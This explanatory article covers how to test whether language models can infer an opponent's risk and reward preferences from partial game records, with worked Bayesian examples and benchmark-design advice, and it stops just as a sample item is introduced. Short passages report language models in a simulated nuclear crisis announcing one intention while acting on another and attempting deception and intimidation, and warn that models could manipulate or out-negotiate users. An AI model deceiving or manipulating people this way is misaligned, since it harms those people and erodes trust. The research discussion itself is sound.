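# Testing whether language models can infer an opponent's risk and reward preferences from partial behaviour

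## What does it mean to infer an opponent's risk and reward preferences?

Opponent modelling means inferring another player's aims, habits or strategy from what that player does. It is an old problem for game-playing programs, and researchers now test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on it. In some tests, the model must infer whether the opponent seeks or avoids risk, and whether it prefers quick gains or larger ones later.

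In a wargame, a simulated battle with fixed rules and a score, the red commander might have to choose between holding safe ground for a certain 5 points and giving it up to attack a defended hill. The attack has an even chance of earning 10 points or nothing. Red attacks and fails, then attacks again when the same choice comes up later in the game. An observer who has seen only these turns must infer red's risk and reward preferences.

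Red may well be a gambler, which is the natural answer. But perhaps red thought the hill was almost empty, is bad at judging odds, or wanted the enemy to watch the hill while red's tanks crossed a river elsewhere. Much of the work on this subject is about telling such explanations apart.

### The basic terms

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the history of an interaction and predicts the other agent's next action, its goals, or its class, such as "defensive" or "aggressive". In this literature, an agent is any person or program that acts. The word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar games, and many researchers still use it even when the other agent is a partner.

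The history normally takes the form of a trajectory, the recorded sequence of situations and actions in a game or operation. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, write it as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where s is the situation at each step and a is the player's action. Red's trajectory starts with "safe ground in hand, hill defended", then "attack", then the state of the board after the attack failed. The situations matter as much as the actions, since the observer would learn nothing about Red's risk preferences from an attack on an empty hill. A partial trajectory is part of this record, such as the first ten turns of a sixty-turn game.

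Risk preference is how far an agent favours or avoids uncertain outcomes compared with a certain outcome of the same average value. The hill fits this definition exactly, because an even chance of 10 points averages 5, which is what the safe ground brings. A risk-averse commander stays put and a risk-seeking one attacks. Economists usually express the difference with a utility function u, which gives the value that a player attaches to each number of points. If the chance of success is p, red does better by its own lights to attack when

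p · u(10) + (1 − p) · u(0) > u(5).

If u flattens as points rise, red values the second five points less than the first five, so an even gamble is a bad deal for red. The gamble is a good deal if u gets steeper instead.

Reward orientation is whether an agent favours quick gains or larger later ones. A common way to put a number on it is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: a gain r that arrives t turns from now counts as γᵗ · r. Suppose red can seize a supply depot at once for 3 points, or spend ten turns preparing an advance worth 8. At γ = 0.9 the advance counts as only 2.8 points and red takes the depot. At γ = 0.95 it counts as 4.8 and red waits. (The depot might also appeal to a patient but cautious commander, since a lot can go wrong in ten turns, so the two traits are not easy to keep apart in practice.)

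Real people do not discount this steadily. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When day 30 comes, they switch and take the $100. An observer who saw only one of these choices would call this person impatient or patient depending on which choice it was, with equal confidence either way.

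Two tasks can test a model's grasp of such traits. Trait attribution means naming an opponent's preference from its behaviour, such as judging whether red is risk-seeking or risk-averse after it has attacked twice. Action prediction means saying what the opponent will do next, with or without being told its preferences, such as whether a risk-seeking red will storm the bridge or dig in. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses both tasks in PsyR-OM-Bench, the opponent-modelling part of its wargame benchmark, and gives the model the opponent's preferences before it predicts. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a model can predict a third attack on the hill from the first two without inferring why red keeps attacking.

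Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and so explain or predict their behaviour. If blue blows up a bridge at night, out of red's sight, an observer with a theory of mind expects red to march to the bridge anyway. Psychologists use stories like this in false-belief tests. Inferring a risk preference is a narrower task, and it concerns a lasting disposition more than a passing state of mind. The neural network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) handled the two separately. One part summarised an agent's character from its past episodes, and another estimated its current mental state from the episode in progress.

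### Preference, belief, skill and strategy

An opponent's choices depend on both its preferences (what it wants) and its beliefs (what it thinks is true), and an observer can easily mistake one for the other. In the hill example, a cautious red commander might value points by their square root. The safe ground's 5 points are then worth about 2.24 to it, and the hill's 10 points about 3.16 times the chance of success, so it attacks whenever it puts that chance above 71%. A gambling commander who values points by their square attacks at anything above 25%. If red's scouts wrongly report an 80% chance of success, both commanders attack. An observer who knows the chance is 50%, and assumes that red knows it too, will mistake the cautious commander for a gambler.

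*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), a study of the models' own attitudes, also separates risk perception, the belief about how dangerous a situation is, from risk attitude, which is what an agent does given that belief. Evans and colleagues give the everyday example of a diner who takes a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. The diner may have been avoiding the temptation of a donut store on the short route, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed and settled for the café as second best.

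An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and on its skill, which is how well it turns what it wants into action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model an agent as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which contains all its rationality, irrationality and bias. The planner applied to the reward produces the agent's behaviour, or policy, π = p(R). An observer sees π and has to infer R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observer cannot determine R and p from π without further assumptions. They also point out that an agent that fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Similarly, an opponent who makes risky choices may dislike risk but miscalculate the odds.

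A strategy is the rule a player follows to decide what to do in each situation. Rahmani and colleagues had language models reconstruct such rules from play. In BattleSnake, where snakes compete for food on a grid, one model inferred that its target ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two were equally good. A rule like that can predict many moves without showing what the player wants. The player might avoid unsafe moves because it dislikes risk, or just because a dead snake scores nothing. Strategy can also change while the preference stays the same. A cautious commander who is eight points behind on the last turn will attack the hill, because staying put guarantees a loss.

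### What an adversary adds

Many systems infer preferences from people who have no particular reason to resist. Evans and colleagues give the example of social networks, which choose stories for users based on their past behaviour. An opponent's preferences are harder to infer, partly because its interests conflict with the observer's. The observer can use what it learns against the opponent, which gives the opponent a reason to change its behaviour. Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) report an example in *Opponent Modeling in Poker*. Their poker program, Loki, did well at first in games over the internet, but then some of the human players spotted patterns in its play and changed their own to exploit them.

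Much of an opponent's situation is also hidden. A large bet in poker is risky with weak cards and nearly safe with strong ones, but the observer usually cannot see the cards. Red's reserves behind the hill pose the same problem. Yin and colleagues say a central difficulty of their own test is that the observer has only partial information and the same action can come from different motives. Rabinowitz and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their network see the whole board and every move.

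Finally, the opponent may mislead on purpose. Billings and colleagues describe a strong poker player who appears very conservative early in a session, then exploits that image once the others rely on it. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports a simulated nuclear crisis in which language models could announce one intention and act on another, and they attempted both deception and intimidation. An observer who takes such behaviour at face value may infer the trait the opponent wanted it to find.

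### From poker programs to language models

Opponent modelling goes back to early game theory. In "fictitious play", a method from 1951, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each move as often as it has so far. Chess programs mostly did without opponent modelling and planned against a faultless adversary, but it proved useful in poker. The poker program Loki kept a table of weights over the 1,081 pairs of cards that an opponent might hold after the first three shared cards. It raised the weights of strong hands when that opponent bet, and adjusted for how often the player had folded, called or raised before. In a simulation of 100,000 hands at stakes of $2 and $4, one copy of Loki with opponent modelling finished about $5,000 ahead at a table with nine basic copies. Billings and colleagues called their work the first successful use of opponent modelling to improve a realistic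 game-playing program. Loki estimated an opponent's cards and betting habits, but it did not need to infer the opponent's risk or reward preferences.

Twenty years later, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the hand-built statistics with a network trained on many simulated agents, which moved around a grid and collected one of four objects. Each agent had its own preferences among the objects, but a fifth of them received a large penalty for every step, so they generally took the closest one. The network could often distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single past path. If an agent had made a long detour for one object, the network predicted that it would go for that object again from anywhere on the grid. It predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would again take whichever was nearest.

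Researchers can ask a language model directly about an opponent's preferences. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suspicion-Agent*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the record of earlier hands in a small poker game and told it to infer beliefs about "the opponent's game pattern/preference". GPT-4 then used its answer to choose how to play. For example, if it judged that an opponent was cautious and held a weak hand, it might raise with an equally weak hand to make the opponent fold. It beat some programs that had learned the game through training, but not those that play close to the game-theoretic optimum. Yin and colleagues asked more specific questions, about two named traits. Rahmani and colleagues tested whether models could infer a target's whole strategy and express it as runnable code. The twelve models they tested closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starter program's behaviour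 and the target's.

### Uses and reasons for testing

Wargaming is the most direct use. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports plans for US Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, then review the games with a tool that includes a language model. Such a review is more useful if it includes a description of the kind of opponent the players faced, but a wrong description would mislead them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning or policy without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose and that others can inspect.

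Game-theoretic tools for cyber defence have mostly assumed that attackers are perfectly rational. *Simulations in Cyber-Security*, a review of the field, cites work in which models of how attackers actually weigh gains and losses predicted their behaviour better, which helped defenders place their resources. Recent studies give language models records from human hackers. Poker players constantly use the same kind of knowledge. Billings and colleagues note that a player who probably has the second-best hand should fold against a strong, conservative opponent but stay in against a weak one who bluffs too much.

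Negotiation shows most clearly that inferring someone's risk and reward preferences can help or harm them. A seller who can tell that a buyer dreads losing the deal might offer a guarantee, which would suit both of them, or might hold out for more money. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) examines whether language-model negotiators that can infer the other side's preferences use them in bargaining. If they do, the people they negotiate with have reason to worry. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) warns that the more accurate a model's inferences about its users, the greater the risk that it manipulates, deceives or out-negotiates them.

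Some experiments support the worry. *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes three experiments in which people played games against a computer. The computer learned from their responses, found weak points in how they made decisions and steered them towards particular actions. The researchers found that the same method could also build trust. The computer worked from patterns in people's choices, and nobody asked it to name a trait, so a system can exploit people without being able to describe them.

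A model's results alone don't show whether it can infer an opponent's preferences. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a repeated hide-and-seek game in which the seeker scores by choosing the same one of two actions as the hider. A seeker can do well against a predictable hider by counting which action the hider has used more often, without any idea of what the hider believes or wants. Xie and colleagues therefore score play, action prediction and belief tracking separately. They found that training could improve a model's play while its reports of the opponent's beliefs stayed less accurate than a constant guess.

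## What can part of an opponent's behaviour reveal?

An observer can infer preferences from moves only by assuming something about how preferences produce moves. Once that assumption is stated formally, the observer can calculate how much two or three moves can reveal. The calculation has four parts: a utility function with a parameter for risk, a discount factor for delay, a choice rule that allows for some randomness, and Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each candidate preference after every move.

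### A worked example

In a version of the earlier hill example with larger numbers, holding the safe ground earns red 40 points for certain, while an assault earns 100 points with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Red values x points at u(x) = xᵃ. Red is risk-averse if a is below 1, risk-seeking if a is above 1, and cares only about the average number of points if a equals 1.

The assault's certainty equivalent, c, is the sure number of points that red would find exactly as good as the assault. It solves cᵃ = 0.5 · 100ᵃ, which gives

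c = 100 · 0.5^(1/a).

For a cautious red with a = 0.5, the assault is worth the same as a guaranteed 25 points, so holding is better. For a gambling red with a = 2, it is worth the same as a guaranteed 70.7 points, so the assault is better.

Real players sometimes pick the option they value less, especially when the two are close. A logistic choice rule allows for this:

P(assault) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 · (c − 40))).

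With a slope of 0.1 per point, a 10-point advantage makes red about 2.7 times as likely to choose the better option as the worse one. The rule compares certainty equivalents because they are all in points, whereas the utilities of players with different a are in different units. The cautious red assaults with probability 0.18 and the gambler with probability 0.96.

If the observer starts with even odds and red assaults, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.956 / (0.956 + 0.182), or about 0.84, that red is risk-seeking. A second assault under the same conditions raises it to about 0.96. If red instead holds on the first move, the probability that red is risk-averse rises to about 0.95 after that move alone, because a risk-seeking player would very rarely pass up this assault.

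Much of the observer's confidence after two moves comes from the set-up. The assault earns 50 points on average, more than the alternative's 40, so a risk-neutral red would usually attack too, with probability 0.73. If the observer adds this third candidate and starts with equal probabilities for all three, the probability of "risk-seeking" reaches only 0.51 after one assault and 0.62 after two. The result also depends on the slope. If red chooses much more erratically, with a slope of 0.02, one assault raises the probability of "risk-seeking" in the two-candidate case from 0.50 to just 0.60.

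The logistic rule is standard in two fields that developed separately. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it in economics to the idea that people choose optimally but respond to circumstances that the observer can't see. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, the choices look random to the observer and follow the logistic formula exactly. Machine-learning researchers reach the same formula by assuming that the agent directly prefers to keep its behaviour somewhat random. The formula therefore treats red's occasional odd move the same way whether it was a sensible response to a scouting report that blue never saw or plain inconsistency.

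In a longer game, each action also has consequences for later turns. The value of action a in situation s is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, p is the probability that red attaches to each next situation s′, and V is the value of carrying on from there. (Here a is an action, not the risk parameter.) An observer who wants to explain red's moves has to work back to r, γ and p together, and the record shows only the choices that they jointly produce.

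### When red's beliefs are unknown

The example assumed that red knows the odds. If red is instead equally likely to believe that the assault succeeds half the time or nine times in ten, and never changes that belief, then there are four kinds of red.

| Red's risk preference | Red's belief about success | Worth of the assault to red | Probability that red assaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (a = 0.5) | 0.5 | 25 | 0.18 |
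| Risk-averse (a = 0.5) | 0.9 | 81 | 0.98 |
| Risk-seeking (a = 2) | 0.5 | 70.7 | 0.96 |
| Risk-seeking (a = 2) | 0.9 | 94.9 | 0.996 |

Averaged over the two beliefs, the probability of an assault is 0.58 for a cautious red and 0.98 for a gambler. After one assault, the probability that red is risk-seeking is therefore about 0.63. Red's belief stays the same on both turns, so for two assaults the observer has to square the assault probability under each belief before averaging. This gives 0.50 for the cautious red and 0.95 for the gambler, which raises the probability that red is risk-seeking to only about 0.66.

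After ten attacks in a row, the probability that red is a gambler is still 0.65. The first couple of attacks almost rule out a cautious red who knows the odds. The other three kinds of red all attack nearly every time, so more attacks can't separate them. Two of the three are gamblers, so the probability stays close to two-thirds. It would help a little if red learned from experience, because an optimist whose attacks kept failing would eventually be discouraged from attacking.

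Evans and colleagues used a program to infer an agent's preferences, false beliefs and impatience together from its path through a simple grid. The program attributed odd choices to false beliefs and strong temptations, much as human judges did. They also found that a few actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences.

Risk preference can similarly be confused with how much a player wants the prize. *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies auctions in which buyers can raise their bids over time. A low bid is a gamble because it brings a bigger profit if a seller accepts it but may win nothing. A bid of 90 could come from a risk-averse buyer who values the item at 100 and wants to be sure of getting it, or from a risk-seeking buyer who values it at 200 and hopes for a bargain.

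Unusually, Qian and Yu could check their estimates, because their data came from more than 9,000 experimental markets in which the experimenter had assigned each buyer's valuation. When they assumed that buyers were risk-averse, they systematically underestimated the buyers' valuations, and a risk-seeking assumption fitted better. Their full method, which estimates risk preference and valuations together, missed the true valuation by about 23 on average, compared with 57 for the best rival method. However, it makes the strong assumptions that all buyers share one risk parameter and that each buyer expects the market to behave as past markets have.

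### Risk and delay

Red takes 40 points now instead of starting a campaign that would bring 100 points in ten turns. One explanation is impatience. If red discounts future points by a factor of 0.9 a turn, the campaign is worth 100 · 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 points.

Another explanation is that red is perfectly patient but expects a 10% chance each turn that something will wreck the campaign. The chance of getting through ten turns is 0.9¹⁰, so the campaign is again worth 34.9 points. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same behaviour. Changing the delay doesn't separate them, because both formulas give 100 · 0.9ᵗ for any number of turns t. A patient and cautious red with a = 0.5 also fits if it expects a 5.1% risk per turn. An observer who labels red "short-term" on this evidence may be describing how risky red thinks the war is rather than how impatient red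 is.

Economists face a related problem when they measure people's impatience. Suppose someone is indifferent between $100 today and $121 in a year. If each extra dollar is worth the same to them, their discount rate is 21%. But if they value money by its square root, they are comparing 10 units of utility now with 11 in a year, and their discount rate is 10%. The rest of the apparent impatience comes from the curve of their utility function, which also makes them avoid risk.

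In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) measured both preferences together in experiments with Danish adults. The participants were generally risk-averse, and accounting for this gave significantly lower discount rates than earlier studies had estimated. A test of reward orientation that ignores risk preference is open to the same error and will tend to make cautious opponents look impatient.

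Estimating both traits at once still requires a model of how they combine. The usual model adds up the discounted utility of each period. For example, a commander might face a choice between two campaigns. The first has an even chance of going well in both halves or badly in both. The second is certain to go well in one half and badly in the other, with a coin toss deciding the order. The additive model values the two equally, yet many people would prefer the second, which can't go badly in both halves. Andersen and colleagues found this kind of preference in later experiments on income over time and concluded that the additive model did not represent their subjects well.

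### What even a complete record leaves open

Some of the difficulty in inferring an opponent's preferences would remain even if the observer had unlimited data and knew exactly what the opponent would do in every situation of the game. This follows from a series of theorems in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

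Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent behaves optimally and worked out every reward function that would make its behaviour optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all moves equally good. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on the selection rule as well as the data.

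Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described exactly what different kinds of behaviour leave undetermined. An agent that always chooses optimally reveals which action is best in each situation, but not by how much. An agent that follows the logistic rule reveals more, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on how much they cost. If red assaults 18% of the time and the slope is 0.1, the observer can work out that the assault is worth 15 points less to red than holding. (This depends on knowing the slope. At 0.05, the same frequency would mean a gap of 30 points.)

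Skalse and colleagues proved that two kinds of ambiguity remain even then. The first arises when outcomes depend on chance, because the observer can learn only the average reward of an action. Suppose three commanders maximise their average reward, and each can launch an assault with an even chance of victory. One gets 100 from victory and nothing from defeat. Another enjoys fighting and gets 50 either way. The third gets 200 from victory and loses 100 in defeat. All three value the assault at 50 and behave identically. If the chance of victory rises to 0.8, however, they value it at 80, 50 and 140. Skalse and colleagues showed that whenever the odds in a new environment differ from those in the old one, the inferred reward may be almost any number.

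The other ambiguity concerns timing. Rewards can move between turns without changing behaviour, as long as each bonus for entering a position is matched by an equivalent charge for leaving it. In symbols, the reward R can become

R′ = R + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each position. Suppose red crosses a river, which earns nothing, and takes a city on the next turn for 10 points, with γ = 0.9. Set Φ to 10 on the far bank and to zero elsewhere. Red now gets 9 points for crossing, nothing for the city, and a penalty of 10 for turning back. The plan is worth 9 points at the outset in both versions, and red makes the same choices throughout. An observer could describe this red as working towards a distant prize or as enjoying an immediate one, which is the very distinction that a question about reward orientation asks for. In a wargame, the published scores help, but only if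 red really does value what the rules reward.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, studied whether an observer who already knows the rewards can infer an agent's risk preference from its behaviour. Their setting is close to a wargame with a public score. They proved that if every action's outcome is certain, behaviour carries no information about risk preference, however many moves are observed. Even when outcomes depend on chance, behaviour may not be enough to identify the preference. They constructed cases in which two utility functions fit the same record perfectly but have no optimal plan in common once the odds or the rewards change.

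A sensible player's attitude to a gamble may also depend on its score so far. Suppose the cautious red in the worked example already has 100 points and applies its square-root utility to its total score. The assault is then worth as much to red as a certain gain of 45.7 points, so red prefers it to the safe 40, even though its risk parameter hasn't changed. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a short game, 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the result suggests that a partial trajectory should include the running score, because otherwise a cautious player with a high score can appear to like risk.

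Discounting creates further difficulties when it doesn't follow the steady γᵗ form, as with the person who switched to the earlier $100. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied such cases, including hyperbolic discounting, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, a person can pay 1 to join a gym, then exercise for a reward of −16, then enjoy a benefit of 30. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, the person values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

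How these people act next depends on how well they know themselves. A naive person joins but then goes home, a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, and a resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discounting. In a wargame, a naive red might spend several turns preparing an advance and then call it off, which blue could easily mistake for caution or a feint.

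Skalse and Abate proved that even unlimited observation of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to predict what they would do if they discounted differently. The result holds in nearly all environments where play must end after a limited number of steps, unless the two ways of discounting treat the first step of delay alike. It applies to observers who already know how the agent discounts. An observer who must also guess this is presumably no better off, though Skalse and Abate left the effects of a wrong guess to later work.

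Armstrong and Mindermann's result, mentioned earlier, is the most sweeping because it doesn't assume that the agent is even roughly rational. The one-line proof is that a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the agent wants is compatible with any reward. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A commander who wants points and pursues them competently is about as simple to describe as one who wants to lose points but always chooses the moves that least serve that goal, and both make the same moves. Watching the agent in many more situations might not help either.

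People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. This limit is less serious than it sounds for a wargame, because it is fair to assume that a trained officer wants to win and is not systematically perverse. That assumption rules out most of the strange alternatives, but it doesn't distinguish a gambler from an optimist, since both want to win.

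### When the opponent is playing against the observer

In all these theorems, the agent acts in an environment with fixed odds. In a game, the assault's chance of success depends on what blue does, and red knows this. Suppose the assault succeeds 90% of the time if blue has moved its reserves away from the hill and 10% of the time if they are still there. The cautious red attacks when it puts the overall chance of success above 63%, so it must think there is at least about a two-thirds chance that blue has moved its reserves. If blue has done so in most of the earlier games, even a very cautious red should attack. Its boldness then comes from what it expects blue to do, and an observer can't see this if the record leaves out blue's past play.

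Economists sometimes handle such cases by assuming equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's. This supplies the missing beliefs, because each player correctly anticipates how the other will play. Qian and Yu point out that finding an equilibrium becomes intractable in games with chance, private information and many rounds. Most wargames have all three features. Equilibrium is also a strong assumption about human players, who may misjudge each other.

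Red can also attack to mislead blue about its preferences. A cautious red values the assault at 25 points and holding at 40, so it gives up 15 points by assaulting. But if blue concludes that red is reckless and keeps troops at the hill when it needs them elsewhere, red may later gain more than 15 points, which would make the attack worthwhile even for a player who dislikes risk.

The possibility of bluffing weakens the evidence even if red never bluffs. Suppose blue thinks there is an even chance that a cautious red would be a bluffer who always assaults. Blue's probability that red is risk-seeking is then 0.62 after one assault and 0.64 after two. These figures are close to those for unknown beliefs because a persistent bluffer, like a persistent optimist, assaults every time.

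A risk-seeking red can also bluff by holding the safe ground to appear timid, but in this example it loses 30.7 points by its own valuation, about twice what the cautious red loses by appearing bold. Blue can therefore trust signs of caution somewhat more than signs of boldness here, though other stakes could reverse this. Bluffing also loses its purpose near the end of a game, when there is little time left to profit from a false reputation. Late moves are therefore less likely to be bluffs, but they are also the moves that a lead or a deficit distorts most.

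### Evidence that separates the explanations

The simplest remedy for uncertainty about beliefs is to make the odds public. If both sides can read the chance of a successful assault from a table in the rules, and red trusts the table, only two of the four kinds of red in the earlier example remain, and the probability that red is risk-seeking after two assaults is again 0.96. Hidden reserves and unreliable scouts bring the uncertainty back, but they also make a wargame realistic, so designers have to trade realism against how well red's preferences can be inferred.

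Varying the stakes also helps, provided the change affects players with different risk preferences differently. A gambler who puts the chance of success at 50% values the assault at 70.7 points, and so does a cautious player who puts it at 84%. Raising the payment for holding doesn't separate them, because both switch at the same point. Doubling the prize for victory doesn't either, because it doubles the assault's value to both. If the prize stays the same but a failed assault earns 30 points instead of nothing, the gambler's valuation rises only to 73.8, while the cautious player's rises to 86.1. If holding then pays 80, the gambler will tend to hold and the cautious player to attack, although their labels suggest the opposite.

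One such choice is weak evidence because, under the logistic rule, it shifts the odds between the two explanations by less than a factor of two. Starting from even odds, it takes about five such choices, all favouring the same explanation, to reach 95% confidence. Guaranteeing the later reward helps show why a red avoids delay. A red who feared losing the campaign should now be willing to wait, whereas an impatient red will still take the quick points.

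Lazzati and Metelli proved that only one utility function would fit if the observer knew everything the player would find optimal under all possible odds and rewards. No real record is nearly that complete, but a more modest variety of odds and rewards still narrows the range of utility functions that fit. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect that data from several environments would reduce the uncertainty about rewards.

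Researchers have had some success inferring the risk preferences of cooperative subjects. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) describes a simulated driving game in which ten people's inferred styles ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. A model that allowed for risk preference matched their driving better than one that assumed neutrality, especially when a collision was possible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, improved on the general approach by choosing which situations to present to the person. Their method looked for disturbances likely to reveal limits of the person's risk preferences that earlier choices had not, so it learned faster and more consistently.

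A player can do something similar in a live game. Blue might thin out its defence of the hill where red can see it, so that red's estimate of the odds is no longer in doubt, and watch whether red attacks. Red may recognise the probe, however, and choose its response to influence what blue believes. A language model that reads part of a finished game can't run such a test. It depends on how varied the situations in the excerpt happen to be, and even an ideal observer, which makes the best possible inference from the same excerpt, would often remain uncertain.

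## How is such a test built, and how does it differ from a theory-of-mind test?

How much a model can infer from an excerpt depends largely on the tester, who has to pick the players, decide which answer is correct, choose which part of the record to show, word the question and decide how to score the reply. A mistake in any of these steps can leave an item with no right answer, or with one that a model can find without thinking about the opponent.

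### Choosing the players

Recordings of real games are the most realistic source of behaviour, because people bluff, get tired and change plans in ways a tester would be unlikely to program. Yin and colleagues, for instance, drew their wargame questions from replays of matches played by people and AI programs. The drawback is that nobody knows for certain what the human players wanted.

Some of them were probably also still learning the game. A beginner who attacks a strong position on turn three may not yet know how strong it is. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that the usual methods for inferring preferences assume a nearly optimal player, which a learner is not. They derived guarantees for some methods of inferring what a learner wants, and proved that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

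A programmed player removes much of this doubt, because the tester writes the preference into the program. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a simulated traveller chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds. Each flight has a departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the traveller has a hidden weight between −1 and 1 for each. The traveller takes the flight with the highest weighted sum of these features. With five possible weights per feature, there are at most 625 kinds of traveller, so a computer can calculate the probability of each kind after every choice.

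Success on a task like this shows only that a model can work out the preferences of players who follow the formula, and real people don't choose that way.

The tester can also have another language model play the opponent, or anyone else whose preferences the tested model has to infer. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had one model play Alice, an office worker who likes Thai and Indian food, and choose what she ate in four scenes. In three of them she ate something else because of illness, her location or what was on offer. A model asked directly for Alice's tastes put 62% of its probability on plain or comfort food and about 5% on the right answers.

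Gelpí and colleagues then had a model estimate how likely each choice was under each of 20 candidate preferences, and combined the estimates using Bayes' rule. This raised the probability of the right answers to 37%. Players like Alice are more lifelike than a formula, but a model told to gamble may still play cautiously, so the tester has to check that its choices reflect the trait.

### Settling the right answer

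When the tester plants the trait, they already know the answer. For human players they don't, and the obvious substitute is to ask experts to label each excerpt. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators independently answer nearly every question in *CogToM*, a large theory-of-mind benchmark. The annotators agreed on all the items about which food a person likes, but on only 77% of the items about what a character would do next.

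Low agreement among experts suggests that an item is ambiguous, but high agreement is less informative because experts can share a mistake. For example, they may think a player likes risk when the player is only overestimating the odds of winning.

A tester can instead compute the label from the player's behaviour, for example by calling red risk-seeking if it took the riskier option in more than 60% of its decisions. This method is objective and easy to apply. But it assumes that a player who often takes risks prefers them, so it mislabels a cautious player who is usually behind and has to gamble to catch up. The tester should also exclude the moves in the excerpt when computing the label, because otherwise a model can score well by counting attacks.

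Questionnaires provide evidence from outside the game by asking players how willing they are to take risks, or to choose between imaginary gambles for money. But people don't always act as they say they would, and someone who is careful with savings may take risks with toy tanks. If a model's answer differs from the questionnaire result, the model may be wrong, or the player may behave differently in games.

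### Cutting the record and wording the question

A longer excerpt usually contains more evidence, but a single well-chosen move can provide more than ten others. In another experiment by Gelpí and colleagues, a simulated diner walks through a set of rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. The diner passes the Chinese restaurant, continues to a third room where the Japanese one is visible, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the diner probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second, but if it was open, the same walk doesn't fit any clear preference.

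The estimates from the step-by-step method shifted most around the visit to the third room. An excerpt that ended before then would have left out the most useful evidence.

The choice of excerpt can also distort a test. A tester who looks for memorable passages will find many attacks and few quiet turns, so bold players will be over-represented. Including the outcome can mislead the reader. When red assaults at even odds, the result depends on luck and is not evidence of red's preferences, but a reader may judge the assault rash if it fails and shrewd if it succeeds. The tester can avoid this by ending the excerpt before the outcome.

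The simplest answer to ask for is a label, such as "risk-seeking" or "risk-averse". Labels are easy to score, but they force a choice even when the evidence is balanced, unless "cannot tell" is an option. A number gives more information. The risk parameter *a* from the worked example would be a poor choice because it has meaning only within one utility formula. It would be clearer to ask how many guaranteed points red would accept instead of the assault.

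A probability shows how sure the model is. If the question is about the next move, the rest of the recording contains the answer, even if nobody knows the player's preferences. However, a model can predict moves without inferring why the player makes them, as the earlier example of a third attack on the hill showed.

A model can also hold more information than its answers show. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate a traveller's preferences from a language model's internal activity. They compared two copies of a model that had been trained in an earlier study, one on the travellers' actual choices and the other on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule. The internal activity of the copy trained on actual choices contained more information about the travellers' preferences than the copy used in its recommendations,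 so a test of the recommendations alone would have underestimated how much information it held.

### A sample item and its repair

The following item is invented.

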